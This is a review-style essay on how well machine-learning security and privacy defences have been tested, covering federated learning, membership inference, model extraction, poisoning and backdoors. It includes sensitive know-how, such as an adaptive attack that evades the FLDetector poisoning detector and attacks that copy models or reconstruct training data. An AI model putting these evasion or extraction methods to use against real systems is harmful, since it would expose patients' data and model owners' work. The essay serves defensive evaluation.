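| Defence | Threat | Target | Data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN: predictions without revealing the input | Extraction, inversion | Cloud-hosted neural networks | Digits, small photographs | Response time, message size |
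| ReDCrypt: special hardware for encrypted computation | Adversarial inputs | Cloud-hosted neural networks | Digits, film ratings | Throughput |
| Arden: noise added before data leave the phone | Adversarial inputs | Networks split between phone and cloud | Digits, house numbers, small photographs | Response time, accuracy, privacy budget |
| Randomness in video analysis | Adversarial inputs | Google's video service | Altered videos | Signal used to detect a change of shot |
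| Image disguising: scrambling pictures before upload | Inversion, attacks with image generators | Cloud-hosted neural networks | Digits, small photographs | Accuracy, visual privacy, Fano factor |
| Training under homomorphic encryption | Exposure of raw data | Cloud-based neural network | Crab, fertility and climate data | Accuracy, training time |
| SecureLR: homomorphic encryption with Intel SGX | Side channels | Cloud-hosted logistic regression | Two medical datasets and an artificial one | Accuracy (area under the curve), complexity, training time |
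| Pelican: comparing web pages with known phishing pages | Evasion | Bitdefender's phishing filter | Two phishing collections | Similarity |
| Rounded probabilities, differential privacy, ensembles | Extraction | BigML, Amazon | Flowers, faces, irises, traffic signs | Attack's success rate |
| Shorter or rounded answers, higher entropy, regularisation | Membership inference | Google, Amazon | Six datasets, including hospital stays | Attack's accuracy and precision |
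| Dropout, model stacking | Membership inference | Google's prediction service | Eight datasets | Attack's precision and recall |
| Changes to a fine-tuned model | Misclassification | Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's toolkit, PyTorch | Flowers, faces, irises, traffic signs | Accuracy, attack's success rate |

Only the last four rows clearly measure whether an attack succeeded. Five others (MiniONN, ReDCrypt, Arden, homomorphic training and SecureLR) measure speed, accuracy, message size or other aspects of performance. Arden also has a privacy budget, which is a calculated limit rather than the result of an attack.

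The remaining three are harder to classify. A similarity score measures how close a page is to a known phishing page, but not how many disguised pages would get past Pelican. Measuring visual privacy is likewise only a substitute for trying to reconstruct a disguised image.

In the video paper, the researchers noticed that Google's service looked only at the first frame of each second, so an attacker could change those frames and viewers would hardly notice. If the service instead picked a random frame from each second of a video with 25 frames per second, it would pick a single altered frame only 4% of the time. Random sampling is a plausible defence, but Qayyum and colleagues note that its inventors did not evaluate it rigorously.

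The count of five could be one too high. Qayyum and colleagues mention a measurement of cache misses, which would be relevant to side channels. They attribute it to the paper on image disguising, but it may belong to SecureLR.

Measuring only speed and accuracy is partly reasonable for encryption, since a proof already covers what the provider can learn. But the proof may not cover the threat in the table. MiniONN appears there as a defence against model extraction, although a customer who receives correct answers can learn from them however well the protocol hides the inputs. Qayyum and colleagues cite researchers who extracted a model through a homomorphic encryption protocol in just this way. (They identify the protocol as SecureLR in one place, but their table of attacks describes one for locating people indoors.)

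Half of the 12 rows name a commercial product or service as a target. This is good evidence that the attacks were realistic, but weaker evidence about the defences. Researchers who attack Google's service through a customer account can't change how Google runs it, so they have to test most defences on their own models or on answers already collected.

The biggest gap is in defences against attacks on training. Five of the attack papers cover backdoors, tampering with training or malicious pretrained models, but the review doesn't match any of the 12 defences to these attacks.

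### Errors in the 2020 review

Qayyum and colleagues checked the preprints with a checklist for unpublished literature. They did not have time to assess the quality of the included studies or validate their content, so careful and weak experiments count equally in their review.

Some of their labels are also wrong. They call the Iris dataset large and MNIST small, but the standard version of Iris describes 150 flowers and MNIST has 70,000 images. They list ReDCrypt and Arden under adversarial inputs, but both are privacy tools, and hiding a photograph from the provider does not stop a doctored photograph from fooling the model.

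The row on rounded probabilities seems to contain another paper's details. Its datasets are almost the same as those in the last row, and the review describes its measure in full as the success rate "given the perturbation budget". That budget is how much an attacker may alter an image, which has little to do with copying a model. In the paper on rounding, Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a copied model agreed with the original. This is still a measure of an attack's success, so the count of four holds, but it is worth checking the original papers before relying on any one row.

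The review's broad conclusions are more dependable because they don't rest on single entries. Qayyum and colleagues found that each attack was confined to a particular setting. Most defences addressed one specific attack, and their inventors did not consider an attacker who adapts. The reviewers also thought there were too few defences, counting 12 papers on defences and 19 on attacks. The imbalance is larger than that, because six of the 12 defence papers also present an attack, bringing the number of papers with attacks to 25.

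### Later reviews of federated learning

Reviewers of federated learning had far more papers to sort. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues ran 59 search queries, screened 2,002 papers and kept 217 with an "impact score" above 5. The version published in 2026 gives the number kept as 203. This cut-off probably favours well-known papers, and a paper can become well known without a good test of its defence.

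*Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026) covers peer-reviewed work from 2023 to 2025. It divides defences into robust aggregation, privacy techniques, anomaly detection and adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs. The main obstacles it identifies are a lack of standard benchmarks, worse performance on heterogeneous data, and difficulty scaling up.

The lack of benchmarks also limits what any reviewer can conclude. If one team tests the median on digits with five attackers and another tests Krum on X-rays with two attackers, their results do not show which rule is better. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running 17 defences against 15 attacks in the same framework, but only in simulation.

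For small connected devices, such as sensors and cameras, the gap between tests and practice may be wider still. Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues analysed 140 studies of defences against poisoning in networks of these devices. Most researchers now combine several methods, but they test them under idealised conditions. According to DIPPER Lab, the Ghanaian research group behind the review, these conditions include identical devices and perfect network connections. The lab also says the reviewers "tested" whether the defences would hold up in practice. The abstract describes an analysis of published studies, so they probably assessed the existing experiments rather than running new ones.

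In an earlier review of the same kind of device, *Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning for Internet of Things*, ElZemity and Arief (2024) concentrated on privacy. They found 980 papers in five databases and another 30 through citations, and kept 49. They concluded that researchers still needed defences against model stealing, evasion and replay attacks (resending an old message). Model stealing is a difficult case in federated learning because every client already holds the model.

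ElZemity and Arief also cite work showing that some defences give false confidence. Rounding gradients or adding small disturbances to them seemed to stop attackers from reconstructing data until Yue and colleagues did so. A paper that proposed such a defence still counts as one tested defence, even after others have broken it.

### What the medical imaging review counted

*Securing Federated Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Abid, Benkaddour and colleagues, 2026) is the review closest to the situation of hospitals that train a model together. One of its research questions was how effective privacy methods are in real medical imaging. Unlike Qayyum and colleagues, the reviewers also rated each study's quality as high, medium or low, but their tables of attacks and defences leave out the ratings.

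It is unclear how many studies Abid and colleagues reviewed. They give the number as 150 in their description of the method and 152 in their conclusion. The 150 may count everything they cite, because their numbered citations also run to 150. Those citations include general surveys and a paper on measuring distances between statistical distributions, which do not test defences for medical images.

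One of their tables lists nine studies of attacks, which they describe as real-world examples. The studies use collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and brain scans, so the images are real, but these are researchers' experiments and not attacks on working hospital networks. Eight of the nine include a defence:

- Four address poisoning. Their methods include detecting unusual clients, suppressing outlying updates and giving suspicious clients less weight.
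- Two use a blockchain against malicious clients.
- Two add noise to updates, or otherwise disturb them, to prevent the reconstruction of images.

A second table lists 12 defence papers, four each on differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and split learning. It gives their data and methods but not what the researchers measured, so readers can't tell whether anyone attacked these defences or only checked that the model still worked.

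In split learning, each client runs the first part of the model on its own data and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the rest. In the version that Abid and colleagues describe, the client also sends the labels. If the client is a hospital, the labels could be patients' diagnoses, so some of the most sensitive information would leave the hospital even though the scans stayed there.

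Abid and colleagues conclude that no single defence is enough and that combining several adds computation and communication. They consider secure aggregation and basic differential privacy mature, and list large-scale deployment, standard evaluation and robustness in real clinics as open problems. "Mature" is a fair description of the two methods, which have good proofs and working software, but it is little evidence of how often hospitals use them.

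*A systematic review of secure federated learning* (Bhutta, Irtaza and colleagues, 2026) examines whether blockchain and multi-party computation can prevent data leakage and poisoning. A blockchain is a shared record that no single participant can secretly change. It could show which hospital sent an update and whether anyone altered it afterwards. But it would record poisoned updates as well as honest ones, so the participants would still need a way to recognise the poisoned ones.

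Abid and colleagues also object that participants have to agree on each new entry, which delays training, and that every hospital would have to store a growing record and connect it to its existing systems. Eight hospitals that already know each other could get much of the same benefit from signed updates and a log that each of them keeps.

### What applied studies use

Reviews of a medical application are a better guide to everyday research than a search for "federated learning defences", because they include papers whether or not those papers mention security. The search would mostly find papers that contain a defence.

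Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, searched four databases for work published between January 2019 and August 2026. They found 6,361 records and included 68 studies. More than half of these did nothing to protect privacy beyond keeping the images where they were:

| Protection | Studies |
|---|---|
| Keeping data local, with nothing added | 36 |
| Sharing only part of the model or other limited information | 16 |
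| Differential privacy | 7 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 6 |
| Blockchain | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

(A study can appear in more than one row.) Sharing only part of a model reveals less, but Shi and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily provide a formal guarantee. The server might still learn a lot from the part it receives.

Only six of the 68 studies trained a model across real, separate sites. Thirty-four divided a dataset artificially among imaginary hospitals, and 32 kept each hospital's data together but simulated the network. Some studies did more than one of these. An artificial division may make the hospitals too similar, or different in ways that real hospitals are not, so a poisoning defence tested on it might perform better or worse in practice.

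A study may use a security method without testing it for security. FL-TrustVCE, which generates artificial contrast-enhanced scans for patients with cancer of the upper throat, uses the robust aggregation rule FLTrust. Its developers had data from 438 patients at 18 institutions. Shi and colleagues report that the developers compared its image quality with that of other models, but they do not mention a malicious institution.

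The pattern is similar in mental health, where *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* found that most of its 17 studies added no formal privacy mechanism. A few used differential privacy or encrypted their updates, and none used secure aggregation. Many of the researchers were testing whether a federated model could predict well, so they had little reason to attack it. But a hospital that copied their set-up for real patients would have almost no protection against a server operator who tried to learn about those patients from the model updates.

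### What counting papers cannot show

The reviews' totals can't be added together because the same paper can appear in several reviews. A large total also doesn't mean that a defence works. Ten papers that each test the median against a weak attack on the same digit dataset might together provide less evidence than one good test on a working system. Khan and colleagues found that tests of federated defences often use easy data and simple attacks.

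Selective publication also distorts the count, because failed defences often go unreported and companies may keep successful ones secret. A search of academic databases would miss Anthropic's posts about its own service, which contain some of the most relevant evidence on model extraction. The posts also came too late for Qayyum and colleagues, who stopped searching before large language models became widely used commercial services.

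Some reviews with a stated protocol do not count tests. One of these, *Federated Learning for Cloud and Edge Security*, examines how federated learning could make clouds safer. It suggests, for example, that federated learning could have reduced the exposure of data in a 2017 leak of more than 14 million Verizon customers' call logs. This proposal is doubtful because a partner's misconfigured storage caused the leak, and training a model elsewhere would not have fixed that.

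### Where each defence has been tried

The matrix combines the reviews with the individual experiments described earlier. It leaves out evasion. The entries mean the following:

- **Live:** somebody tried the defence against this threat on a commercial service.
- **Simulated:** researchers tried it in simulation or on their own machines.
- **Cost only:** researchers measured speed or accuracy and relied on a proof for the protection.
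- **Proposed:** somebody suggested it for this threat without a reported test.

A dash means there is no entry from either the reviews or the experiments. An asterisk marks a defence that Google's keyboard also uses, though Google's published measurements do not show how well the live system would withstand an attack.

| Defence | Exposure of training data | Membership inference | Model extraction | General poisoning | Backdoors |
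|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Simulated* | Simulated* | Proposed | Simulated, as part of FLAME | Simulated, as part of FLAME |
| Secure aggregation | Simulated* | – | – | – | – |
| Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation | Cost only | – | Proposed | – | – |
| Protected hardware | Simulated, on real chips* | – | – | – | – |
| Image disguising | Simulated, with indirect measures | – | – | – | – |
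| Robust aggregation | – | – | – | Simulated | Simulated |
| Blockchain | Proposed | – | – | Simulated | – |
| Rounded or hidden probabilities | – | Simulated | Simulated | – | – |
| Regularisation, dropout and model stacking | – | Live, but inconclusive; simulated | – | – | – |
| Interface limits and account monitoring | – | – | Live | – | – |
| Watermarks | – | – | Simulated | – | – |
| Altered answers for suspected copiers | – | – | Proposed | – | – |
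| Proofs of training | – | – | – | Proposed | Proposed |
| Further training against a known backdoor | – | – | – | – | Live; simulated |

An entry records that somebody tried the defence, not that it succeeded. Researchers got past both watermarks and protected hardware, for example.

The evidence for the three live entries also varies in strength. The comparison of Amazon's settings did not isolate the effect of regularisation, and the researchers who weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo already knew what the backdoor did. The evidence for interface limits consists of Anthropic's early figures for its own safeguards and changes made by OpenAI and Google.

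None of the live entries comes from federated learning. Anyone with an account can test a prediction service, but a realistic test of a federated system needs its operator's cooperation, and often its clients' too. The six cancer studies that trained across real sites had that cooperation, so similar projects could include a deliberately malicious client in a trial run.

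## How well the defences were tested

Researchers can test a defence and still learn little about it, for example if they choose data on which attacks do little harm anyway. In February 2025, Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning for flaws of this kind. They call the papers top-tier but don't explain how they searched for them or which ones they left out, so their percentages may not hold for the whole field.

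| Flaw | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% relied on MNIST digits | Models learn digits so easily that an attack may fail without a good defence |
| Identically distributed data | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more |
| Slow training | About 40% had clients send one gradient per round | Attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small systems | Only 24% tested the cross-device setting | A defence for 100 clients may not work for a million phones |
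| Simple attacks | About 40% used attacks such as random noise or false labels | Stronger attacks already existed |
| Overall accuracy | Only 4% reported results per client | An average can hide the clients that suffer most |

Some of these numbers don't match Khan and colleagues' own list of the 50 papers. They state in their abstract that about 30% of the papers used only MNIST, but the list has six such papers (12%). About two thirds of the papers used MNIST, usually alongside other data, so the 30% may be its share of all the datasets used. The list also has only one paper (2%) with results for each client.

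### The trimmed mean on harder data

Khan and colleagues reran three of the defences, usually with 20% malicious clients and an attacker who could see the honest updates. They started with the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. Their main attack was the Fang attack, which they call Stat-Opt. They also used Dyn-Opt, which searches each round for the largest harmful shift that gets past the server's rule.

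The table shows accuracy under attack, with accuracy without an attack in brackets:

| Condition changed | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced by CIFAR-10 photographs | 96% (98%) | 43% (71%) |
| Slow training replaced by federated averaging, on digits | 80% (92%) | 96% (98%) |
| Mildly uneven data replaced by very uneven data, on pictures of clothing | 80% (88%) | 59% (86%) |
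| Fang attack replaced by Dyn-Opt, on the very uneven data | 59% (86%) | 51% (86%) |

The trimmed mean would have seemed to work if it had been tested only on digits with federated averaging. Slow training made the same defence look worse, because the attackers had 2,000 rounds to do damage instead of 50.

The results also depend on how researchers make the data uneven. One common method gives every client about the same number of pictures and, except at its most extreme setting, some from every class. Even at that extreme setting, accuracy under the Fang attack was 75%, compared with 59% for the method in the table, which varies both the number of pictures and the mix of classes, as real data usually do. A paper that reports a test on heterogeneous data may therefore have used an easy kind.

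Overall accuracy can understate damage too. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the pictures from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attack cut overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, but the average accuracy across classes fell from 52% to 27%. Accuracy on the large class was still 64%. If the small classes were rare diseases, a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would underestimate the harm.

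### Getting past FLDetector

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, proposed to catch malicious clients by checking whether their updates are consistent over time. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one:

$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then, and $H$ estimates how much that change affects the gradient. The client's score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the clients in the high-scoring group and restarts training.

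Zhang, Cao and colleagues reported that FLDetector also caught attackers who had adapted to it. Khan and colleagues designed a better adaptive attack. A malicious client calculates the update the server predicts for it, then adds a harmful shift equal to the average distance between all clients' predicted and actual updates. If that distance is 0.05, an attacker who sends the predicted value minus 0.05 gets an ordinary score. Because the next prediction starts from this altered update, the shifts can total 1 over 20 rounds.

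FLDetector was tested against the attack in 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious clients. It missed every malicious client in 20 combinations and some of them in another ten. In one of the tests it also removed 62% of the honest clients.

This attacker knows more than the original paper allowed for, since Zhang, Cao and colleagues assumed that attackers see only their own clients' updates. But an attacker could probably estimate the average distance from the clients it controls. More importantly, Khan and colleagues counted the clients that escaped detection but did not report the model's accuracy under this attack. An attacker who stays close to the prediction may escape detection but do little harm.

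FLDetector can also fail against attackers who haven't adapted to it. When Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or labels in FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each writer is a client, FLDetector missed every malicious client. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, also found that FLDetector often failed when clients' data differed.

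### Recovering a poisoned model

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is used after the server has identified the attackers. Retraining without them would make every honest client repeat its work. To reduce this work, the server saves all updates during the original training, then retrains the model by estimating most of the honest clients' new updates from the old ones. Clients compute real updates only in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

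Khan and colleagues confirmed that FedRecover works on digits, where it restored accuracy to 91% after the attack had lowered it from 92% to 80%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the recovered models were 11 and 19 percentage points less accurate than models that had never been attacked. Khan and colleagues attribute this to larger estimation errors on harder tasks.

Recovery also depends on identifying the malicious clients correctly. When detection missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones, the recovered FEMNIST model reached 67%, barely above the poisoned model's 66%. Cao and colleagues had reported that FedRecover tolerates such mistakes. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues compared FedRecover with full retraining after the same mistakes, while Khan and colleagues compared it with a model that had not been attacked.

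### When the tests exaggerate the threat

Khan and colleagues ran a much larger test, using posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In each round, the server drew 50 users and combined their updates with a plain average, without any defence. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious but had no effect when the share was small enough. Khan and colleagues give that threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another.

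Even 2% would be nearly 7,000 users, which gives the attacker about one client per round. But the threshold depends on the data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues had earlier found some damage on three other datasets with only 0.01% malicious clients. The Stack Overflow test also covered only general damage, so it provides no evidence about backdoors.

Flaws in testing can therefore make attacks look too strong as well as too weak. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some gradient inversion attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider the threat limited in practice and found that simple processing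 of the gradients can be an effective defence.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to privacy. When Valadi and colleagues attacked the object detector YOLOv8-nano, the measure that guides the attack's search differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. The usual 32-bit numbers are too coarse to capture such a small difference, so the attack failed until the researchers switched to 64 bits. If they had stopped at 32 bits, they might have reported that the detector was safe.

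Researchers can limit these errors by testing under conditions that work against the result they hope to show. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did this for CENSOR, their defence against gradient inversion, by giving the attacker updates from a single image. A test meant to show that an attack is dangerous should instead use realistic batches and trained models.

### Audits of privacy defences

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) retested five defences against membership inference, none of which offers a formal guarantee. Its main objection to the usual tests is that they average over all records. A program that reveals whether one particular patient was in the data, and nothing about anyone else, would pass such a test if the dataset were large enough.

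The average is misleading for ordinary models too. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. Measuring this for every picture took 20,000 trained models. Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 records, such as pictures with false labels, designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and needed only 64 models per defence.

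The researchers also adapted the attack to suit particular defences. A defence called HAMP randomises the model's confidence scores, which limited the standard attack to finding 2.1% of members of the training set. An attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. The attack found 72.2% of the mislabelled pictures under another defence, which trains the final model on synthetic pictures alone and had seemed one of the most private. Across the five defences, the new tests found from two to more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual ones.

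None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD with very little noise. Even HAMP, the best of them, leaked ten times as much as a DP-SGD model with slightly higher accuracy. The DP-SGD model's ε was above 3,000, so it had no useful privacy guarantee either, and a future attack might do better against it. Aerni and colleagues used one dataset and chose the five defences as examples, so their results don't show what share of published privacy defences would fail.

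Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They worry that developers who use it to measure privacy will choose needlessly strong defences and lose accuracy. This doesn't contradict the audit, which measured how exposed the worst-protected record could be, not how likely a real attacker is to exploit that exposure.

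A larger audit, from October 2026, covers model inversion, in which an attacker with a copy of a finished model reconstructs what its training images looked like. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences on face-recognition models. They made two simple changes to the standard attack, using a different error measure and steps ten times as large. The table shows how often a separate program matched the reconstructed face to the right person, for some of the models:

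| Defence | Standard attack | Best attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS still helps, but its advantage over no defence has shrunk from 72 percentage points to 28, and TL-DMI now looks better. The results also depended on which program was used to recognise the reconstructed faces. For one model, the usual program recognised 43.0% of them, while a program trained to withstand altered images recognised 90.1% of the same faces.

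Tests have overstated the strength of some defences since at least 2020. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) re-examined two defences whose inventors had reported that attackers could do little better than guess, and concluded that such tests severely underestimated the risk. *Learning To Invert* (2022) used a simple adaptive attack to break existing defences against gradient inversion. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), removing revealing tokens from a language model's vocabulary left a simple attack with a 54.8% chance of ranking a member above a non-member, but an adapted attack raised this to 69.4%.

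### No audit of extraction defences

There seems to be no comparable audit of defences against model extraction. The nearest one, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks. It found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and analysed the 47 that target image classifiers. Few of these papers stated what the attacker knows and can do, and some of those that did ran experiments that didn't match what they had stated. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other. Without agreement on which attack is strongest, it is hard to tell whether a defence has been seriously tested.

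*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, found no standard way to report attacks or defences. It also noted that few researchers considered adaptive attackers, a similar point to one Qayyum and colleagues had made in 2020. Some newer papers do consider them. *ADAGE* (2025) proposes adding noise to the answers of models that analyse networks, and tests this defence against three adaptive attackers. One of them repeated each query up to 200 times and averaged the answers, but this hardly improved the attacker's copy of the model.

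### A checklist for judging a defence

The questions below combine these audits' recommendations. FedRecover is the example because Cao and colleagues describe their tests in detail, although the paper dates from 2022.

| Question | FedRecover |
|---|---|
| Are the data realistic? | Partly. Two of the four datasets are simple pictures, but one comes from 30 people's phones, with each person as a client |
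| Does the test match the intended use? | No. The paper aims to spare phones and small devices, but the tests have at most 100 clients, and all of them take part in every round |
| Are the attacks strong? | Yes. The attacker knows every honest update and by default controls 20% of the clients |
| Did the attackers adapt? | Slightly. In the backdoor test, attackers that escaped detection enlarged their updates to make up for those removed |
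| Does the defence beat a simple alternative? | Doubtful |
| Do the results cover the worst-off clients or records? | For workload, yes. For accuracy, no |
| Does the defence create new costs or risks? | Yes. The server has to keep every client's updates |
| Has another team repeated the test? | Yes. Khan and colleagues confirmed the results on simple pictures but not on harder data |

The stored updates took up about 200 gigabytes in one of Khan and colleagues' tests on digits. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the server after training could steal them, which would make gradient inversion possible long after the clients had finished. Phones that take part only once leave too little history for the server to estimate their later updates.

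Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover saves clients 88% of the work of retraining for 2,000 rounds. Almost all of this saving comes from the schedule. By default, clients compute real updates only in the first 20 rounds, the last five and every tenth round in between, which is about 223 rounds, or 11% of the total.

Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds of federated averaging to reach 98% on the same digits. In another test, they gave FedRecover and ordinary retraining the same number of real updates, and retraining was more accurate, at about 80% against 76%. But federated averaging requires more computation per round. Cao and colleagues found that retraining with 50 batches per round used 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much computation. The extra computation could matter for a phone, but a group of hospitals with their own servers would probably do better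 to retrain and delete the old updates.
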